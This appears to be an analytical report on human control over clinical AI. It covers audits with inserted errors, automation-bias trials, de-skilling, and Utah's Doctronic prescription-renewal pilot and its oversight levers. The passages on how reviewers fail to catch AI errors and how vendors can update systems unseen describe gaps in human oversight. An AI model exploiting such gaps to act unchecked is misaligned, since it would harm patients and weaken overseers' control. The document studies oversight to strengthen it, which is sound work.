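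### Where the tests fail

Some harms are too rare to show up in a sample. To show with 95% confidence that a fatal error occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals, the clinic would need to audit 30,000 requests without finding one, which would take more than eleven years at 50 a week. STPA is more helpful here because it is a way to identify the worst that could happen without estimating how likely it is. The staff can then insert that error and see whether anyone stops it, though this works only for dangers somebody has thought of.

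Auditing is also difficult when the right answer is unclear. Two good physicians may disagree about whether to lower a dose. The clinic could have two auditors judge each request independently and count their disagreements separately. If they agree that one decision in a sample of 50 was wrong and disagree about five others, the sample's error rate is between 2% and 12%. Publishing only one of those figures would hide the medical disagreement.

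People may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and that this may inflate their accuracy. Tests aren't always easy to hide. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners described some test images that were visibly edited and others that put the weapon where no terrorist would, because it would be too easy to find. The clinic can tell its physician that some requests are tests without saying which, but it can't hide a rehearsed stop from the people who have to carry it out. A real stop, at night or during flu season, might well take longer than 40 minutes.

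### A verdict for the clinic

A useful verdict doesn't name a single controller. It states who controls what, over which cases and within what time, and gives the evidence. With the invented results above, the clinic's would be:

| Who | Controls what | Over which cases | Within what time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Whether to renew, change or refuse | The 100 flagged requests a week | Six minutes each, before the order goes out | He corrected 18 of 20 inserted errors |
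| Medical director | The limit on kidney tests | Every request for the drug | By the next morning | All 40 predicted proposals changed |
| Medical director | Stopping the AI | All requests it hasn't finished | 40 minutes, but staff can then handle only 80 of the day's 200 requests | Rehearsal on a Tuesday morning |
| Vendor | Which requests the AI flags | All 1,000 requests a week | Overnight, without the clinic's consent | The director's new setting left the flags unchanged, and an update changed them |
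| No person | The decision in each case | The 900 unflagged requests a week | Before the order goes out | The AI sends these orders itself, and a clean audit of 50 allows an error rate of up to 6% |

The fourth row contradicts what the director believed at first. She could ask the vendor for a working setting and for the right to refuse an update until her staff have tested it on last month's requests. If the vendor agrees, she should change the setting again and check whether the flags change before she puts her name in that row.

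## Do clinicians control the steps they are asked to check?

The renewal clinic's physician corrected 18 of 20 inserted errors, which is good evidence that he controls the requests he reviews. Physicians tend to describe control in other terms. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital, which was preparing to adopt patient records with automated decision support. The physicians thought aloud while sorting descriptions of what such a system might do. Almost all wanted a physician to keep final responsibility. For that, they wanted to feel in charge, to have a general idea of what the system was suggesting, and to be able to overrule it at any time.

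Van Cauwenberge and colleagues report that feeling in charge mattered more to these physicians than actually being in charge. This is their interpretation of what the physicians said about imaginary systems, and they did not measure how much control the physicians would have had. Many of the physicians also preferred a system they could overrule only by giving a good reason, so that colleagues couldn't make unsafe decisions on a whim. The researchers conclude that the physicians wanted only very limited control.

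Sterz and colleagues would call being able to overrule the system causal power, and having a general idea of the suggestion part of epistemic access. None of the three criteria requires that the physician would notice a bad suggestion. One physician came close to such a requirement when he compared the system with a colleague, whom he could ask for reasons and argue with. With the AI, he said, "it ends with a suggestion".

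Medical students disagree about how much they need to understand about AI systems. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students and described two types, with many students in between. "The one relying" would use a system if good studies and a proper approval process showed that it reduced harm. "The one controlling" would also want to know enough about how it works to judge its output for an individual patient. Relying on a well-tested system may be best for patients, but a physician who only does that leaves the checking to the people who approved it.

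Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that physicians have freedom to decide because it helps them serve their patients, and that this freedom may be limited where something else serves patients better. They add that a physician may reject a recommendation, and sometimes must, if she has arguments that it isn't best for the individual patient. She can do that only if she can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

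### Wrong advice on purpose

Researchers test this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians assessed written descriptions of patients. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), recommendations from a systematically biased AI made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

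Wrong suggestions from an AI can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and radiologists who used a product that was wrong this often might soon stop trusting it.

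Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

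That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound recommendations. If the errors made no difference to those cases, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. The trial had no group without AI to separate the two. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

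All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't make them immune, but it may have helped. The trial couldn't show whether it did because it included no untrained physicians.

### A citation that seems to fit

A physician could check a recommendation against its sources if the system provided them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right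 answers to wrong ones.

The most useful results come from cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Who was right at first | What the physician should do | Did so when a citation seemed to support CORA | Did so when none seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| The physician | Keep their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

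Physicians almost always resisted CORA's wrong answers when no citation seemed to support them. When a citation did seem to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), nearly as often as they adopted CORA's correct answers when a citation seemed to support those (77%). Because the 65% comes from only 23 cases, the true difference between the two rates could be larger, or there might be none.

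They had good reason to give weight to the citations. By the majority judgement of three physicians, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% when none did. Always trusting a well-cited answer would work well on average, but a physician who is there to catch CORA's mistakes needs to catch the well-cited ones too, and these were the ones physicians missed. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways.

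Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, features such as heatmaps or confidence scores improved accuracy or made the AI's output easier to interpret. In 22, some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. An explanation improves a physician's access to a step if it lets her discover that the AI is wrong, but one that would look equally convincing whether the AI was right or wrong only makes her more likely to agree.

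### Pairs that do worse than the better partner

Clinicians sometimes fail to reject bad advice, and they also ignore good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) measured the combined result in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields. They compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairs scored a little under a quarter of a standard deviation below the better partner (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

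Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) point out in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* that this average combined gains and losses. Working together improved on people's performance where they were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). This makes sense if people can often recognise the mistakes of a weaker AI but have more trouble knowing when to overrule a stronger one.

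Newer trials have mostly found that AI helps physicians, but there is little sign that physicians with AI do better than AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians diagnose difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them. The clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. The AI alone scored at least as high as either AI-assisted group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

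*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 American generalists wrote plans for cases that a primary-care physician might refer to a specialist. Physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the AI's recommendations from those conversations alone, so the physicians must have contributed something the AI missed.

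These physicians had full control over what went into their plans, and they left out useful advice. Some of the omissions may have been deliberate. The scoring was strict about omissions, including counselling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may not have seen all of this as part of their job. Even so, a reviewer who rejects good and bad advice alike has no more control over the quality of the result than one who accepts both.

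### Which errors do clinicians catch?

Clinicians can overrule an AI when they have their own basis for judging its answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had the right answer and saw no good evidence for CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Very experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced radiologists did.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports some of the most reassuring figures, from a randomised trial of an AI that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease. In 5,264 readings with the AI's help, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses that they got wrong without it. They abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 12 times. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings, a far lower rate than in the experiments with planted errors.

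The same figures are less encouraging if the pathologist's job is to check the AI. In 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its answer, so pathologists corrected at most 27 of its errors (22.5%). The AI did little harm because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without it. But pathologists are a poor safeguard against the AI's errors if they find the same cases hard. The AI made the pathologists more accurate, even though they rarely caught its mistakes.

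Errors of omission are particularly hard to catch because, as Wu and colleagues observe, an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one. When they tested AI systems working on their own, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed.

### When the skill fades

A physician may no longer practise the skills he needs to add what the AI left out, or to keep his own answer when it is better than the AI's. Funer and Wiesing describe de-skilling as the gradual loss of skills because they go unused or have become less relevant.

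The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

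The researchers suspected that doctors had come to depend on the AI and looked less carefully without it. But this was an observational study, so something else could explain the six-point drop. Critics pointed out that the centres were doing many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Even if the AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A change in attention is at least as plausible and might be easier to reverse. A follow-up study should measure the same doctors repeatedly and compare them with colleagues who never used the AI.

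Whatever the cause in Poland, lost skill would weaken a physician's control even if the formal process stayed the same. Suppose the renewal clinic's physician, who catches 90% of the 16 errors in each week's flagged requests, gradually declines to catching only 70%. The errors he misses triple, from 1.6 a week to 4.8. He still has six minutes per request, the same buttons and the same authority to refuse. His causal power is intact, but he has lost some of his epistemic access because he recognises fewer of the errors in front of him.

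He may not notice that he has lost some of his skill, since the AI is right about the other 84 requests and his days go much as before. The loss would show up if someone inserted errors again, or if the AI went down and he had to work without it. The clinic would need his skill most when the AI was down, so the loss also weakens the director's power to stop the AI.

### Answering before the AI does

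One common proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is appealing because it makes them think about the case and gives them an answer to defend. In Strong and colleagues' review, AI support for detecting bleeding inside the skull worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

Direct evidence that the order matters is weaker. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI's opinion first or give their own first. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. But the researchers planted no errors, and seeing the opinion of a usually correct AI first will tend to raise scores, so we can't tell from this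 trial whether answering first protects people from bad advice. Any protection is incomplete, because Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted with wrong ones.

When clinicians answer first, their answers can also bias the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found a similar effect using 61 published case records. The AI models' lists of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations before the models were given the clinician's reasoning, and in 93.5% afterwards. Misleading reasoning from the clinician made 14 of the 21 models significantly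 worse at diagnosis.

A physician who tells an AI her diagnosis and sees it agree might mistake that agreement for an independent second opinion, when it partly reflects what she typed. The software could avoid this by giving the AI only the patient's information and showing the two answers side by side once both are final.

Another approach is to tell physicians which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though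 the true benefit could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The traffic light directs physicians' attention to where it is needed, as the flags do at the renewal clinic, and it raises the same question of who sets it. If all three rating models miss the same errors as the AI, the light will be green on the errors that physicians most need to catch. A clinic that uses a traffic light should insert some errors that get a green light and check whether its physicians catch them.

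### What a signature is worth

Of the 100 flagged requests at the renewal clinic, 16 contain errors. Suppose the physician never changes a correct proposal. The likelihood that an order he signs exactly as the AI proposed it is wrong then depends entirely on the share of errors he catches.

| Errors he catches | Proposals he signs unchanged | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16% |
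| 20% | 96.8 | 13.2% |
| 50% | 92 | 8.7% |
| 90% | 85.6 | 1.9% |

The signature looks the same in every row. It shows that the order couldn't go out without him and that he had the authority to refuse it, but only testing can show how much safer it makes the order. If he never notices missing kidney tests, his signature on a renewal that needed a kidney test adds no more safety than the one in the top row, whatever his average.

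If the clinician recorded his own judgement before seeing the AI's proposal, each signature would be more informative, even if he became no more accurate. Suppose he writes "hold until kidney test", then sees the AI's proposal to renew and signs it. The record shows that he noticed the problem but gave way, so the clinic can ask what changed his mind. If he had written "renew", the record would show that he missed the problem before the AI could influence him. In that case, better evidence from the AI might have helped, but more freedom to overrule it would not have.

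## Who controls care when AI handles some patients alone?

At the renewal clinic, 900 orders a week go out without a physician reading the request. Utah has begun a pilot that could lead to a similar arrangement for real patients. Since the winter of 2025–26, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through a website run by Doctronic, a New York company whose AI questions the patient and proposes whether to renew. In October 2026, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a physician still had to approve every proposed renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Some early news reports had wrongly said that AI was already renewing prescriptions without doctors.

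Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) and its Division of Professional Licensing (the Division) agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against Doctronic for twelve months. The terms are in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although "Draft" remains in the title.

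### Which renewals qualify

Doctronic may renew prescriptions only for drugs on an approved list. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the number as 190. The list in the signed agreement has 192 entries, and the Office has since removed two: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. Most of the remaining drugs treat common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

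The pilot excludes controlled substances, ADHD drugs and injections. Becker's reports that it also excludes pain management drugs, but the list of allowed drugs includes ibuprofen, naproxen and other ordinary painkillers, so the exclusion presumably covers opioids and similar drugs. The list also includes two strong blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

The AI can only renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

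A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software looks up her latest prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the drug requires. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software proposes it. It must pass the request to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the order.

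These checks rely on what the patient reports and what the records contain. Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, published the objection that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says a patient may mention a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, and somebody has to judge whether the drug caused it.

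### The first 250 prescriptions

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients, and phase two the next 1,000. Under the stricter rule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now stays in phase one until it reaches 250 prescriptions, and the Office has to approve the move to phase two.

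Under the old rule, blood thinners could have left phase one because of good results with asthma inhalers. The new rule prevents this, but the groups may still be broad. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the groups are these classes, the cardiovascular group contains about 40 drugs, and 250 prescriptions spread evenly among them would be about six per drug.

Even if all 250 cases were alike, finding no errors in them would not rule out an error rate as high as about 1.2%, by the formula for audit samples. Reviewers would have a 78% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 1,000 (0.999^250). If the original phase two had followed, bringing the total to 1,250 reviewed cases, the chance would still have been 29%. In phase three, a 10% sample of a month's 1,000 renewals would miss a single faulty one nine times out of ten.

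These figures assume the reviewers recognise every error they see, which is optimistic when they are checking a machine's proposals. How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the drug. An error rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for vitamin D, which is also on the list, but not for a blood thinner taken by someone who has developed a stomach ulcer.

### What the reviewers found

Origo reports that the AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases during the first months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the other 28% of cases, the AI requested more information, such as a laboratory test. Physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of these. At those rates, in 1,000 cases, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the AI's 720 proposed renewals and find about 87 of its 280 requests for more information too cautious.

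A disagreement isn't necessarily an error by the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement it reported, and it rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate". But the company supplied both the cases and the ratings. The state has since arranged for a third party to validate the reported data.

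The agreement uses how often the AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark, but sets no minimum. For newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the Office describes a standard of at least 95%. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that, but so might many physicians if they agree with each other no more often than they agree with the AI.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI working alone, because physicians could have stopped any dangerous renewal. The page also says that outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, though the Office thinks these are unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet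 have robust evidence of benefits.

### Who holds each lever in Utah

The agreement and the Office's later answers make it possible to say who holds the six levers over the whole process.

| Lever | Who holds it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Division of steps | The Office, which must approve the move to review after the fact | Doctronic proposed the phases |
| Entry | The Office approves the list of drugs | Doctronic can suggest drugs, and patients choose whether to use the service |
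| Error costs and thresholds | The Office and the Division approve the benchmarks | Doctronic proposes them, and outside clinicians advise |
| Escalation rule | Doctronic builds the automatic triggers, within the approved plan | Patients and pharmacists can send single cases to a physician |
| Updates | Doctronic | The Office can demand extra safeguards |
| Stopping | The Office or Doctronic, at any time and for any reason | The medical board can recommend it |

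It is unclear whether the Office could impose a shorter list of drugs on Doctronic without the company's consent. One clause lets the Office's director amend Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the Division, but another requires both sides to sign any change to the agreement, including its attachments. In practice, the Office can require further safeguards and end the agreement if Doctronic refuses.

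The state probably has the least control over updates. No clause specifically requires the Office to approve a new version of the software. Doctronic plans to train the AI on clinical outcomes, so the software in phase three may differ from the version whose proposals physicians reviewed in phase one. If an update changed which cases the AI escalated, the Office might have to infer this from the company's monthly reports. The Office could check for such changes by testing every new version on the same set of invented patients, as the renewal clinic's director does.

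The reviewing physicians hold none of the six levers. In phase one they control individual renewals, and in phase two they see each renewal only after the pharmacy does. The Office nevertheless says that a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Approval through a protocol can give those physicians real control, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, but only if they can inspect how the protocol works and change it.

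### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may develop side effects, start other drugs or stay for years on a treatment that no longer suits them. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months.

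The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the Office had "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot, and that the board's role was advisory.

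Physician review addresses the worry about individual patients in phase one. But the board was also asking who controls the whole process, including who decides whether an AI should renew blood thinners and when physicians should stop checking first. A promise that physicians will review every case doesn't answer that question, especially when the plan is for them to stop. The state's claim that it can cancel the pilot is a better answer, provided it would learn of a problem in time.

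State officials hope the pilot will lower costs, prevent missed medication and give clinicians more time for complex cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* also says that the state wants real-world results to inform wider practice. These are serious reasons in a state where, according to Doctronic's proposal, all but five counties have a shortage of primary-care physicians in at least part of the county, and some have no primary-care physicians at all. A patient there who can't renew a prescription through the AI may run out of pills.

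Doctronic makes much stronger claims for its system. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" and says it runs more checks than a typical visit includes. The company's main evidence is its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the physician's 99.2% of the time. But the study did not test prescription renewals, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) notes that nobody had independently reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

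The American Medical Association objects to AI working without physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI could greatly improve medicine but poses serious risks when used without physician input. The association warns that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes such opposition mainly to economic fears. Physicians have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, and Doctronic has an interest in taking it over, but we can't judge from these interests how often the AI misses a bleeding ulcer.

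The board has gained some influence since then. It has set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office to discuss new proposals. Nolla Health's AI began issuing first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels in Utah in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

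Nolla's AI makes a larger decision than Doctronic's because it starts treatments, but it is limited to eight medicines that patients put on their skin. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly after they are issued, and then reviews at least 10% each month. The Office says that a severe adverse event in a pilot of this type will stop the AI from acting alone and bring back full physician review. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic return. Adding one would be useful because the state would no longer have to choose between leaving the pilot as it is and ending it.

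Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Any extension is up to the Office, which will have to decide how much of this to include in the terms.

### Letting AI sort the mammograms

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a process that used AI to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to the process that began with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists could also see the scores and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

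Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the other group. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692. About the same share of women in each group were called back and turned out not to have cancer, 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some of them might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group (93 women). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new process was not meaningfully worse, which it did.

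The MASAI trial compared two complete processes and followed the women long enough to find some of the errors that everyone had missed. Utah's benchmark is whether a physician agrees with the AI at the time, so it can't reveal a mistake they both make. We can't tell from the MASAI result how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the images. The trial also covered only one AI system in one country's screening programme.

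A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial and could call back even a woman with an AI score of 1, so radiologists kept control of every case. But they did not choose which mammograms got a second reader. Whoever set the cut-off at a score of 10 made that choice, and lowering it to 9 would have given thousands more women a second reader.

### Letting AI finish a defined group of cases

In *The Case for Delegated AI Autonomy for Human AI Teaming in Healthcare* (2025), Jia, Evans and colleagues propose that an AI act alone for some patients and only support the clinician for others, according to criteria agreed in advance. They apply these criteria to a tool for histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. They aim to use the AI where it is strong without relying on it where it isn't, and to save the time clinicians now spend confirming its easiest answers.

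The proposal depends heavily on whether anyone can identify the cases an AI can safely handle alone. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of biopsies overall. It would make far too many errors to handle them all alone, but it might be almost always right about the 40% it rates as clearly normal. To show with 95% confidence that it misses disease in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no misses. A sample of 3,000 biopsies of all kinds would be too small, because only about 1,200 of them would be ones the AI rates as clearly normal.

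The case for this kind of autonomy is stronger if the clinician adds little. Clinicians who see only easy cases may stop looking closely, and those cases take time away from difficult ones. But the AI may classify a patient with an unusual disease as normal and, for the same reason, not involve a clinician. A hospital could reduce this danger by using separate evidence, such as the patient's age, symptoms and earlier results, along with the AI's score to decide which patients the AI handles alone.

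Jia and colleagues' paper argues for a design but does not report how patients fared under it. MASAI doesn't provide that evidence either, because its AI only reduced the number of readers from two to one.

### Letting AI take the history

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) shares the work on each case with a physician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a version that interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. AMIE then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary-care physician later reviews and edits these and decides what the patient will hear.

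The researchers compared this system with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary-care physicians who worked under the same restriction, in 60 scenarios played by actors. Independent raters judged that the AI took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group of clinicians. Physicians also spent less time reviewing its work than full consultations had taken in earlier research. The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians, who had no experience interviewing patients by text without being allowed to advise them.

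In this design a physician makes every decision, but she works from a history that the AI took, so it may not be the safest of the four. If the AI never asked whether a patient with chest pain had recently been on a long flight, which can cause blood clots, the summary may be accurate and still leave out the most important fact. A physician in the room could have asked as soon as it occurred to her, but one who reviews the case hours later has to notice that the question is missing and go back to the patient.

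The physician would have more control if she could have the AI ask the patient more questions, read the whole conversation, and add a question to all future interviews about chest pain. The last would also let her protect patients she never sees.

### One scan or the whole service

Radiology departments already assign these kinds of action to different people. If an AI update makes the software miss small wrist fractures, a radiologist who spots one can correct the report on that scan, and the patient gets a plaster cast. But the next patient's scan goes through the same software. To protect later patients, somebody has to act on the whole service. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the clinical lead does this by suspending the AI for the affected conditions.

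| Who | What they can change | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The report on one scan | That patient |
| Clinical lead | Whether the department uses the AI for wrist scans | Every later patient with a wrist scan |
| Vendor | The software | Patients at every hospital that installs the correction |

The clinical lead depends on the radiologists to report the errors they correct, because otherwise a single fault will look like unrelated slips. If five radiologists each correct two missed fractures in a month, nobody may suspect the update until someone adds up all ten. In Utah, the Office has the same power to suspend as the clinical lead, but it learns of most disagreements through the company whose software caused them.

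In their systematic review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (2023), Hille, Hummel and Braun examined who is supposed to exercise control in health care and how. They found no robust account of meaningful human control in the literature, which most often named clinicians as the people in control. They propose a broader understanding with three kinds of action: enabling, exercising and evaluating control.

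In Utah, the Office enables control by approving the list of drugs and the conditions for each phase. A physician exercises control by rejecting a renewal, and the Office evaluates control by auditing the results. Calling clinicians the controllers fits well only with exercising control, and it will fit less well in phase three, when physicians will read at most 10% of the renewals.

### What patients control

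Patients in Utah have some power over their own cases. They can choose not to use Doctronic. Those who use it must be told they are dealing with an AI, and they can ask for a physician at any point without giving a reason. They can also complain to the Office, which says first-hand accounts inform its audits.

Letting patients ask for a physician protects them much better when the AI wrongly refuses a renewal than when it wrongly approves one. A patient who is refused knows straight away that something may be wrong and has good reason to ask for a person. But if the AI wrongly approves a renewal for a man who doesn't know that his kidneys are failing, he has received what he asked for and has no reason to question the order. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he has causal power but lacks epistemic access. Patients therefore can't replace physicians as a check on dangerous renewals, which are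 the main concern.

The patient may also know something important that the process ignores. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because the shared ideas they need are missing.

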